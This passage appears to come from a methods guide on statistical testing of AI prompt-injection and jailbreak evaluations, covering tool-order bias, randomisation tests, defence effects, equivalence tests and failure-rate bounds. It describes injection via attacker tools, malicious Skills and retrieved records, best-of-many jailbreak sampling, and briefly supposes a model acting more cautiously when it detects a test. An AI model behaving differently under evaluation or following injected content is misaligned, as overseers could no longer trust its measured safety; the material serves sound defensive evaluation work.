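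Sorting the tools alphabetically would make the order predictable, but it introduces a bias. The benchmark's attacker tools have capitalized names and its ordinary tools have lower-case ones, and computers usually sort capitals first. Sorting therefore always puts the attacker tool first, and reverse sorting always puts it last. Three of the seven agents were clearly more vulnerable with the sorted list:

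| Agent | ASR, reverse-sorted | ASR, sorted | Verdicts changed, up / down | p-value by case | p-value by scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 48.2% | 84 / 9 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.027 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.8% | 25.2% | 28 / 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.047 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 29.1% | 35.7% | 33 / 7 | 0.0002 | 0.41 |

The p-values by case come from McNemar's exact test, and those by scenario come from a sign-flip test on the ten scenario totals. Both include a correction for testing seven agents.

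Only the order differed between the runs, so no test is needed to show that it changed these verdicts. A p-value matters only for a claim about other cases. If cases from the same scenario share a cause, the last column is the right one to use, and it gives no good evidence that Mistral-Nemo would react the same way in new scenarios.

### Drawing the order on purpose

The proposed remedy is to shuffle the tools separately for each case using a random *key*, a long number that the evaluator draws and records. A cryptographic function combines the key, the case and each tool to give that tool a number, and the agent sees the tools in the order of their numbers. Anyone with the key can reproduce the shuffles.

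Changing the hash seed changed no verdict for any of the seven agents when the key was fixed. Changing the key still changed 13.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts on average, because the model has to see the tools in some order. But the evaluator now chooses that order through the key and can average over several keys.

The disagreement between runs also shows how noisy the ASR is. If a case succeeds with probability *p* under a random key, two runs disagree on it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance of its verdict. If *I* is the average share of verdicts on which two runs disagree, and the cases vary independently, the average ASR over *K* runs of *C* cases has variance

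*I* / (2*CK*).

For Llama-3.1-8B, *I* is 0.136 and *C* is 400, so the ASR of a single run has a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Averaging over eight keys reduces it to about 0.5 points.

Bounite and Iklassov checked this formula on *null runs*, repeated runs of the same undefended agent, where any difference is noise. With the ordinary hash seed, the variance of the ASR averaged 1.7 times the formula's prediction across the seven agents. Simulated independent cases produced a ratio that large only 1.6% of the time. With a separate shuffle for each case, the ratio was 0.9 on the three agents that had twelve keys each.

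The hash seed probably raises the variance because one number sets the order in every case. For example, all 40 cases in a scenario share the same two ordinary tools, and the seed affects those names the same way each time. By the design-effect formula, an average correlation of less than 0.002 between cases is enough to multiply the variance of a 400-case average by 1.7. A nominal 5% test that assumed independent cases would then have a false positive rate of about 13%.

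The evidence for this excess is weak, since each agent had only three to six seeds. McNemar's test rejected the null hypothesis for 3 of the 52 pairs of null runs, close to the expected 5%, although pairs that share a run aren't independent.

### Twelve runs and 924 reassignments

To test a defence, the evaluator runs the benchmark under six keys with the defence and six other keys without it, then compares the two average ASRs. If the defence does nothing, any six of the twelve runs could have been labelled "defended". There are 924 ways to choose six runs from twelve, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/924, or about 0.002.

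The unit of analysis is a whole run of 400 cases, so the cases don't have to be independent of each other. The test requires independent random keys and otherwise identical treatment of the two arms. It is easy to break the second condition by accident, for example by running each arm on its own server. On a similar benchmark, two servers with the same settings and seed disagreed on 116 of 397 verdicts, a difference that could create an apparent effect.

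Models behind commercial interfaces also add noise. Repeating an identical run changed 13.8% of verdicts for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. In principle, the test can handle this noise if the evaluator also randomizes the order in which she runs the two arms, but small effects would be harder to detect.

To measure the test's power, Bounite and Iklassov planted artificial effects in the twelve undefended runs of Llama-3.1-8B. In each of 2,000 replicates, they divided the runs at random into two arms and made a random set of cases fail in every run of one arm. The tests detected the effect this often:

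| Planted drop in ASR | Randomisation test, six runs per arm | McNemar's test, one run per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 74.5% | 12.8% |
| 3 points | 100% | 29.5% |

Most of the gain probably comes from having six times as many runs. The variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 1.8 points for the difference between two single runs and 0.75 for the difference between two averages of six, so a three-point drop is easy to miss with single runs but obvious with the averages. The percentages give only a rough idea of the test's power because every replicate reuses the same twelve runs.

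### Using the same keys in both arms

The first tests of real defences showed a weakness of using separate keys. The *sandwich defence*, which repeats the user's task after every tool result, appeared to raise the ASR on Qwen3.5-9B by 1.2 points (p = 0.013 after correction for six comparisons). But the undefended agent was also 0.8 points more vulnerable under the defended arm's keys than under the other six, so more than half of the apparent effect was a chance difference between the two sets of keys.

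Running both arms under the same keys removes this difference, because each case then has the same tool order with and without the defence. Each key gives one change in attack success rate (ASR), which a sign-flip test treats as one unit. With eight keys, the smallest possible p-value is 0.008.

Bounite and Iklassov had already looked at several sets of results by this point, so they wrote down a final test before running it. It used eight new keys and compared the sandwich defence with no defence on two agents. The changes in ASR, converted to numbers of successful attacks out of 400, were:

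| Key | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | Average, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −16 | −18 | −22 | −19 | −19 | −22 | −24 | −14 | −4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +4 | +2 | −1 | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 | +0.3 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, all eight differences favor the defence, which gives the smallest possible p-value, 0.008. The average difference is about 16 standard errors from zero, so the p-value is this large only because there are just eight keys. *Holm's correction* multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, so with two comparisons 0.008 becomes 0.016. For Qwen3.5-9B, the five nonzero differences have 32 possible sign patterns. Four are at least as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.125.

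The null hypothesis of this test is that the changes in verdicts favor neither side. A defense that changed nothing would produce eight zeros on a server that always gives the same output for the same input, but repeating the task changes the text the model reads, so it was always likely to change a few verdicts.

The result supports the claim that the sandwich defence lowers Llama-3.1-8B's ASR on these 400 cases when the tools appear in random order. A claim about new attacks or scenarios would have to use the scenario as the unit of analysis, and there are only ten scenarios.

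### A test for the worst case

A p-value is valid only if the tools were ordered at random, so it doesn't protect against someone who tries several seeds and reports the one that makes a defence look best. Bounite and Iklassov propose a *margin test* for that situation.

The test runs each arm under two seeds and counts how many verdicts change. Each changed verdict can move the attack success rate (ASR) by at most 1/400. If a new seed changes a share *m*_A of the verdicts in one arm and *m*_B in the other, the difference between the arms can move by at most *m*_A + *m*_B, a limit it reaches only if every change pushes it the same way. An effect counts as due to the defence only if it exceeds this margin under both seeds.

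For Llama-3.1-8B, changing the seed changed 59 verdicts without the sandwich defence and 44 with it. This gives a margin of 103/400, or 25.8 points, while the measured reductions were 4.5 and 1.8 points. Averaging over six keys per arm lowers the margin to 15.6 points, which is still more than three times the 4.8-point effect. The margin test therefore doesn't attribute the effect to the defence, although the sign-flip test detects it easily.

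The two results are compatible. The sign-flip test can find a small effect because random changes mostly cancel, but the margin test allows for the possibility that none do. That possibility is plausible, since 84 of the 93 changed verdicts for Llama-3.1-8B moved in the same direction when sorting put the attacker tool first.

Failing the margin test is weak evidence against a defence because the test can miss real effects. In the planted-effect experiment, it attributed none of the effects on Llama-3.1-8B, even one of 10 points. Passing is a strong result, but it covers only seeds or orders that change no more verdicts than the measured ones did. Across 18 combinations of agent and defence, five effects passed. Four were reductions in the attack success rate and one was an increase.

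### When the agent stops acting

Even an effect that passes the margin test may not mean the agent is more secure. The benchmark counts an attack as failed if the agent never calls the attacker tool, which includes cases where the agent calls no tools.

The largest reduction came from a defence that puts a warning around the task. It lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's attack success rate (ASR) by about 26 points, but it also cut the share of cases in which the agent called any tool from 94.6% to 40.8%. In 76 of the 110 attacks it stopped, the agent called no tools. Among cases in which the agent did call a tool, the ASR fell from 32.8% to 11.9%, so the defence probably did more than make the agent passive.

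A defence that puts markers around the task did worse. It lowered Qwen3.5-9B's ASR by more than 8 points, but among the cases where the agent acted, the ASR was 26.0% with the defence and 24.5% without it. The agent's success rate on its ordinary tasks fell from 33.5% to 14.8%.

Bounite and Iklassov recommend reporting the share of cases with at least one tool call, along with the attack success rate (ASR) among those cases. This rate can mislead because the defence affects which cases have a tool call. If a defence mainly stops the agent from acting on hard tasks, the remaining cases differ from the full set, and reassigning the arm labels doesn't correct for that.

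### Counting runs or scenarios

Evaluators can check whether a result depends on what they count as one observation, even though most can't draw tool orders for every test. Gao, Liu and He (2026) made this check in *RUNTIMETICKETS* for a defence against malicious *Skills*, packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a task. The defence checks every outgoing transmission against the needs of the current task. They compared it with a fixed list of permitted destinations and with no defence.

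Each test pair has a malicious Skill and a harmless counterpart. Before testing any defence, Gao and colleagues selected the pairs whose attack an undefended agent would attempt. They ran these pairs on four combinations of agent software and model. An unauthorized transmission got through in 27.5% of attack runs without a defence, 15.8% with the fixed list and none with the new system. Fisher's exact test comparing the new system with the fixed list, with each run as one observation, gave a p-value of 0.03.

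Runs of the same malicious Skill are unlikely to be independent, so the study also counted each pair once. At least one unauthorized transmission reached a receiver in 90.9% of pairs without a defence, 45.5% with the fixed list and none with the new system. These percentages and the reported p-values are consistent with counts of 10, 5 and 0 out of 11 pairs. The sign test gives p = 0.002 for the new system against no defence and p = 0.06 against the fixed list.

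Only five pairs differ, so the sign test could not have given a lower p-value. A one-sided test would have given 0.03, and it would have been defensible if Gao and colleagues had planned it, because the new system can only tighten the fixed list's permissions. The study shows convincingly that the system is better than no defence on attacks of this kind, but the evidence that it beats the fixed list falls just short of the usual significance threshold.

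The move from 0.03 to 0.06 reflects a slight difference in the outcomes measured as well as the change of unit. The analysis by pair also counts any unauthorized transmission that reached a receiver, including in attempts that never finished normally.

The healthcare study *Why Trust Your Agent?* gives a cleaner comparison because its two tests use the same scores. It had 20 scenarios with malicious text in the records that a medical-report agent retrieves, and 20 with it in free-text patient fields. The results over all five models were:

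| Location of the malicious text | ASR, original | ASR, redesign | Trials improved / worsened | p-value by trial | Scenarios improved / worsened / tied | p-value by scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved records | 31% | 10% | 22 / 1 | < 0.0001 | 13 / 1 / 6 | 0.002 |
| Patient fields | 42% | 25% | 21 / 4 | 0.0009 | 10 / 2 / 8 | 0.039 |

Both improvements remain statistically significant after the change of unit, although the second p-value rises about fortyfold. The 20 scenarios may provide fewer than 20 independent units for the patient fields, since most of those attacks used the same patient encounter.

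The scenario-level test supports a claim about similar scenarios on these five models. Extending that claim to other models would require treating each model as one unit. All five models improved on both kinds of attack, but five units are too few to reach significance at the 5% level.

The average also hides that the redesign barely affected attempts to change the reported diagnosis through patient fields, which succeeded in 23 of 30 trials before the redesign and 22 of 30 after. The attacks were grouped by goal only after the results were known, so this breakdown is exploratory. Still, anyone deploying the agent would need to know about this weakness, and neither p-value in the table reflects it. All the changes were made together, so the comparison can't show which part of the redesign helped. In addition, one person scored the attacks, knowing which design had produced each output.

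### Tests within a single session

*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents' responses show patterns typical of people, such as cooperating after a partner has cooperated. Four models each completed ten psychology experiments in a web browser, ten times per experiment, for a total of 400 sessions. Each session is one episode in the terms used here and has between 16 and 200 trials.

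The benchmark runs a separate statistical test for each pattern in each session. A pattern scores 1 if it is significant in the expected direction, 0.5 if it is in that direction but not significant, and 0 otherwise. Random behavior earns some points under this rule, since about half of all null effects point in the expected direction. Fernandez and colleagues therefore applied the same scoring to an agent that presses keys at random. It averaged 0.184, compared with 0.490 for the models in sessions with enough data to measure.

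Consecutive trials in a session can depend on each other, for example because an agent keeps repeating its last answer. The benchmark allows for this by reducing the sample size in tests of a single proportion and by resampling blocks of neighboring trials in paired contrasts. In the main scores, the correlation tests and some of the other contrasts use ordinary p-values, so they may reject the null hypothesis too often. An appendix repeats every test with block resampling.

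Short sessions, by contrast, can miss a real tendency. In an experiment with 16 trials, a two-sided exact test against a 50% chance rate needs at least 13 responses in the expected direction to reach significance. An agent whose true rate is 70% reaches 13 in only about a quarter of sessions, even if its trials are independent. Detecting that tendency 80% of the time would take about 50 trials.

One of the study's main findings is that 60 of 139 combinations of model and pattern passed in some sessions and failed in others. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in how the agents behaved. But a test with low power will also give mixed results when the agent behaves the same way every time, so a failed test in a short session is weak evidence that the pattern is absent.

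For a claim about one model on one experiment, it would be better to calculate the size of the pattern in each of the ten sessions and run a sign-flip test on those ten numbers, which could detect weak but consistent tendencies. The test would still need at least six sessions with usable data. In 83 of the 400 sessions, the benchmark could not test any pattern, mostly because the agent stopped too early or varied its answers too little.

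Fernandez and colleagues leave an untestable pattern out of a session's score instead of counting it as absent, but a session with no testable patterns scores zero for this part. Qwen3-VL-235B often stopped before the end, so its rank depends on which sessions count. It comes last of the four models when every session counts, with an overall score of 26.4 out of 100, and third when only the sessions with enough data count, with 48.3. The average over all sessions suits a claim about how well the model completes experiments and shows the patterns, while the average over sessions with enough data suits a claim about how it behaves when it produces enough data.

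## When do many episodes without a failure show that a model is robust?

As with the five coin tosses at the beginning, failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that there is none. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to a user's state, human raters found safety failures in 6 of 72 cases under the policy being tested and in 1 of 72 without it. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.116, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points. The policy may do no harm, or it may add about 15 failures per 100 cases, so *PresenceBench* rightly makes no claim either way.

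If the lack of a significant difference counted as proof of safety, a model could pass just because the evaluation had too few trials to detect a real difference. With three trials per arm, Fisher's two-sided test can never find a significant difference at the 5% level, so every model would count as robust.

### Testing for a difference too small to matter

An *equivalence test* uses the reversed null hypothesis mentioned earlier, that the true difference is at least as large as a margin *m*, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual method, called *two one-sided tests*. For an estimated difference *d* with standard error *s*, the evaluator calculates

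(*d* + *m*)/*s* and (*d* − *m*)/*s*.

In a large sample, she can reject a true difference of −*m* or lower if the first number is at least 1.645, and a true difference of +*m* or higher if the second is at most −1.645. If she can reject both, she declares the arms equivalent. Each test uses the full 5% level because the true difference can't be in both ranges. This gives the same result as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −*m* and +*m*.

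Suppose the margin is 3 points and a defence appears to lower an assistant's success rate on ordinary work by 1 point. With a standard error of 1 point, the 90% interval runs from −2.6 to +0.6, so the arms are equivalent. With a standard error of 2 points, it runs from −4.3 to +2.3, and the result is inconclusive. With a standard error of 0.4 points, it runs from −1.7 to −0.3, so the loss is statistically significant but small enough to ignore.

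A *non-inferiority test* uses only one of the two tests. It suits most defences, because it isn't a problem if a defence also makes the assistant better at its work.

Choosing the margin is the hard part. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) accept that people will disagree about it and ask researchers to state and justify their choice. Lakens suggests that researchers with no other basis for a margin use the smallest effect their study could reliably detect. That would be a poor rule for safety claims, because researchers could then use a tiny evaluation to dismiss a 20-point loss as negligible.

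Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, prefer to report the smallest margin the data support, about 2.6 points in the first example above. Critics object that a margin taken from the data always passes its own test. Koobs and Koning reply that a decision-maker can still use it as an upper bound on the difference. Both points seem right, as long as the evaluator reports the bound without calling the result "equivalent". *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) follows this practice by calling its margins exclusion bounds, and it treats one of them, 0.43 standard deviations, as too wide to support a finding of no effect.

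Few developers who claim equivalence seem to test for it. Many of them release compressed models, which store numbers less precisely to reduce running costs, and describe the loss of quality as negligible. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 such claims from research papers, model cards and vendor documentation, and found none with a numerical margin stated in advance.

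A model's behavior can also change while its score stays the same. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original on the same task. The two had identical accuracy in 145 of these, but in 128 of the 145 they got different items right. A new version of a defense could likewise keep the same failure rate while failing against different attacks.

The amount of disagreement determines how many items an equivalence test needs. If two models are equally accurate but disagree on a share *p* of the items, the difference on each item has variance *p*. A one-sided test then has 80% power with

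(1.645 + 0.842)² × *p*/*m*²

items. In one of Singh's experiments, two compression methods differed by only 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems but disagreed on 17.7% of them. For a margin of 2 points, the formula gives 2,730 items.

Singh presents 2,730 items as the requirement for equivalence, but that number is correct only for non-inferiority. An equivalence test has to pass a one-sided test in each direction, and with that many items it would pass both only 60% of the time. Lakens's formula therefore replaces 0.842 with 1.282, which raises the requirement to about 3,780 items.

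All of these calculations rely on a bell-curve approximation. In simulations of clinical trials with success-or-failure outcomes, *Testing non-inferiority of a new treatment in three-arm clinical trials* found that large-sample tests usually had false positive rates above their intended 5%.

### Why the sign-flip test can't simply be shifted

An evaluator who doesn't want to assume a normal distribution could add the margin to every difference and then run a sign-flip test. This works if the treatment changes every unit by the same amount, or if the differences are symmetric about their average. Success counts rarely meet either condition, because an agent that already fails a task can't do any worse on it. Wilson (2026) points out in *Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes* that a constant nonzero effect on success-or-failure outcomes is possible only if every unit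 would have had the same result without treatment.

Suppose an update to an agent turns success into failure on 3% of tasks and changes nothing on the rest. The true loss is 3 points, so a valid test at the 5% level should lead us to conclude that the loss is smaller than 3 points at most 5% of the time. But a random sample of 50 tasks has a 22% chance of including none of the affected ones. Every before-and-after difference is then zero, and adding the 3-point margin makes each one +0.03. With 50 positive differences, the sign-flip test gives a tiny p-value, and we would wrongly conclude that the loss is below 3 points.

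Wilson offers an exact alternative for pairs with one trial per arm, where a coin toss decided which member of each pair got the treatment. The method rejects a given total effect only if McNemar's test rejects every pattern of individual effects that adds up to it. Checking every pattern would be slow, but Wilson proves that one is always the hardest to reject, so the analyst has to test only that one.

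In Wilson's example of 1,000 pairs, only the treated unit succeeded in 70 pairs, only the untreated one in 30, both in 100 and neither in 800. The ordinary one-sided McNemar test of no effect on any unit gives a p-value of about 0.00004. A test of no *net* benefit for the treated units has to allow for successes that the treatment prevented as well as those it caused. The combination of the two that is hardest to reject gives a p-value of about 0.012. Repeating the test for other values of the net benefit produces a confidence interval for the average effect, which the evaluator can compare with her margin. The interval applies only to the pairs in the experiment.

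With several trials per episode, she can use the e-values described earlier. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) builds confidence intervals from bets of this kind, and they are valid at any sample size if the observations are independent and have known limits. For the update above, let *d* be the new success rate on a task minus the old one. Under the null hypothesis that the average loss is at least 3 points,

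*E* = 1 + *d* + 0.03

is an e-value. An unchanged task multiplies the evidence by 1.03, and a ruined one multiplies it by 0.03. Fifty unchanged tasks bring the product to only 4.4. Reaching the threshold of 20 takes 102 in a row from the start, which happens 4.5% of the time if the update really ruins 3% of tasks.

### What zero failures rule out

A claim that failures are rare needs an upper bound on the failure rate. If each of *n* independent trials fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The one-sided 95% *Clopper-Pearson bound* is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

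*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If the failure rate were above this bound, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* episodes would be less than 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is close to 3/*n*, which doctors know as the *rule of three*.

| Independent trials, no failures | 20 | 60 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the failure rate | 13.9% | 4.9% | 3.0% | 0.99% | 0.30% | 0.10% |

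When there are failures, the upper bound is the failure rate that would give a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 0.99% to 1.6%.

The trials have to be independent. If 300 trials are 60 episodes of five trials that always have the same outcome, the evaluator has only 60 observations and the bound is 4.9%. If the trials agree only partly, the right bound lies between 4.9% and the bound for 300 independent trials. Because 300 trials without a failure look the same whatever their correlation, she would have to estimate the correlation from other data, such as the undefended arm.

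Or she can use the 4.9% upper bound, which is valid however the trials within an episode depend on each other, as long as the episodes are independent. It bounds the share of episodes with at least one failure in five trials, and the failure rate per trial can't be higher than that share.

The bound also assumes that she would have reported any failures. Suppose a team reruns a suite of 299 trials after every failure, each time with a small patch that does nothing. If the true failure rate is 1%, the team has about an even chance of a clean run within 14 attempts.

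### How much a clean benchmark should change beliefs

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this calculation to safety benchmarks. A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts has just under a 5% chance of giving none on 299 prompts. A clean result on 299 prompts therefore excludes a harm rate of 1% at the 5% level. Excluding a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 prompts. Of the eight benchmarks that Kaur examined, seven have at least 299 prompts, but the largest has only 2,100.

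For rarer harms, a clean result may barely change what an evaluator should believe. Suppose she uses AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, to test whether a model's harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. The chance of a clean result is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one. Dividing the first by the second gives a *likelihood ratio* of 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence. If she thought the two rates equally likely before the test, she should now give the higher one a probability of 44%. A single harmful answer would instead have raised that probability from 50% to 61%.

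The same clean result is much stronger evidence about common harms. If harm rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely beforehand, the likelihood ratio is 0.07, which lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. Comparing two models is harder than bounding the rate of one. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power.

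These figures assume a fixed scoring rule and approximately independent trials with the same harm rate. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from a few templates, which provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts. The design effect measures this loss. Human red-teamers also build on their earlier attempts. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, and that an independent replication must start again with a different person or seed.

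A campaign like this can still provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. In an invented example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence for a harm rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1%. But if the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would give a ratio of only 0.67.

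Evaluators therefore need to know how often the attack works on a model with the weakness. They can measure this by running the attack on such a model, which Kaur calls a *positive control*. The attack's success rate against an acceptable model is harder to measure because someone first has to decide which models are acceptable.

### One attempt or a hundred

Models that each fail in 1% of trials can pose very different risks. The following table compares two such models. The first has an independent 1% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the prompt. The second always fails on one prompt in a hundred and never fails on the others.

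| What the attacker does | Chance of success, first model | Chance of success, second model |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with a random prompt | 1% | 1% |
| Five attempts with the same random prompt | 4.9% | 1% |
| 100 attempts with the same random prompt | 63% | 1% |
| 100 attempts, each with a new random prompt | 63% | 63% |

The 63% is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰. Repeating a prompt doesn't help against the second model, but trying new prompts does. An evaluation with one trial per prompt can't distinguish the two models.

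Suppose an evaluator wants to show that an attacker with 100 attempts at one scenario succeeds less than 5% of the time. If every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, that chance must be below about 0.05%, and she needs about 5,840 clean trials to show this. Alternatively, she can draw 59 scenarios at random and make 100 attempts at each. If all 59 are clean, the upper bound on the share of scenarios that fail within 100 attempts is 4.95%. This takes about as many trials (5,900) but requires no assumption about how attempts within a scenario are related, so it seems better for a claim about repeated attempts.

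### When two attack success rates are comparable

The number of attempts can also distort comparisons between attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a study of *jailbreaks*, which are methods for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method on one Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival. But its own method picked the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the rival had one response. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts.

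Chouldechova and colleagues also tested a smaller Llama 2 model by repeating 160 requests 50 times each, at a high temperature and without a jailbreak. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different scorers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of a jailbreak's apparent power may come from repetition.

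They give two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The first, *conceptual coherence*, is that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing. This requires a precise threat model, which states what counts as success, which distribution of harmful goals the claim covers, and what the attacker knows and can do. The evaluator must also state how she combines several attempts at one goal. The second, *measurement validity*, is that the observed rates estimate those quantities accurately. A significance test addresses only the random error in the estimates.

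Scorers are a common source of the remaining error. If the true success rate is *α*, and the scorer flags a share *t* of real successes and a share *f* of failed attacks, the expected attack success rate is

*tα* + *f*(1 − *α*).

In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the scorer is right 80% of the time on both. Most of its mistakes on the first system are missed successes, and most on the second are false alarms, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. With enough trials, that difference would be statistically significant in an exact test. They recommend checking the scorer separately for each system and each attack method.

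### What no test supplies

Missed successes also weaken a clean result. If the scorer catches only 60% of real successes, 300 clean independent trials bound the rate of flagged successes at 0.99% and the true rate at 0.99%/0.6, or about 1.7%. Medical studies can miss side effects in the same way. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers told that a drug caused no serious harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it.

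A statistical bound applies only to the population from which the evaluator sampled. Kaur describes an extreme case in which all the harm comes from a type of prompt that is very rare in the test and very common in use. The test could find no failures even though the model fails most of the time in practice. Evaluators who test attacks rarely have a list of possible attacks to sample from. They usually write prompts by hand or reuse someone else's, and no formula can determine what population those prompts represent.

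Some collections include prompts that don't match their labels. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that a jailbreak study had used to test for political activities that OpenAI's policy forbids. Complying with one prompt would clearly break the policy, while seven prompts were borderline and two were clearly harmless.

Kaur compared two popular benchmarks of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmarks had little in common with the queries. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary use, but they may still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could be used to check this.

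Even a perfectly representative sample of past attacks is weak evidence about how a model will fare against an attacker who adapts. Such an attacker searches for the prompt that works best, so the average result over random prompts doesn't limit how often she can succeed. For example, the defence that Zhang and colleagues tested stopped every fixed attack on one model but not every adaptive attack.

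The evaluator can account for adaptation by treating each whole campaign as one trial. If 20 independent campaigns all fail, the upper bound on the campaign success rate is 13.9%, and this bound applies only to attackers with similar skill, time and access. Even this bound would be too low if the model behaves more cautiously when it detects a test.

### Wording a claim to match its evidence

A well-worded claim specifies both the bound on the failure rate and the population of cases it applies to. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), a study of AI-written engineering models, found no failures in 604 cases. It reports with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.5% for cases from the mixture of four AI systems it evaluated, and states that this bound doesn't extend to arbitrary inputs.

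The same approach works for a red-team result. Suppose a team has a library of 2,000 prompt-injection scenarios. It draws 60 at random and attacks a defended assistant five times in each, using fixed attack templates. The scorer records no successful attacks. Without the defence, the same attacks succeed at least once in 41 of the 60 scenarios, so the attacks work. To check the scorer, people find one real success in each of 50 other scenarios run without the defence, and the scorer catches 45 of these successes.

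The team might want to write that none of 300 attacks succeeded and that the assistant is therefore robust. But the independent unit is the scenario, and the scorer can miss successes. To keep 95% confidence overall, the team allows a 2.5% chance of error for each of the two estimates. Sixty clean scenarios then give an upper bound of 1 − 0.025^(1/60), or 6.0%, on the share in which the scorer would record a success. The Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the share of real successes that the scorer catches is 78%. Dividing 6.0% by 78% gives 7.6%, if the scorer is as good at recognizing successes against the defended assistant. The team can write:

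> We drew 60 scenarios at random from our library of 2,000 and attacked the assistant five times in each, using fixed attack templates. With the defence on, our scorer recorded no successful attacks. Allowing for successes that the scorer may have missed, we are 95% confident that at least one of five such attacks would succeed in fewer than 8% of the library's scenarios. Without the defence, at least one of the five succeeded in 41 of the 60 scenarios. We did not test longer series of attacks, attackers who adapt to the defence, or attacks from outside the library.

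To lower the 8% to 1%, the team would need at least 299 clean scenarios, even with a perfect scorer.
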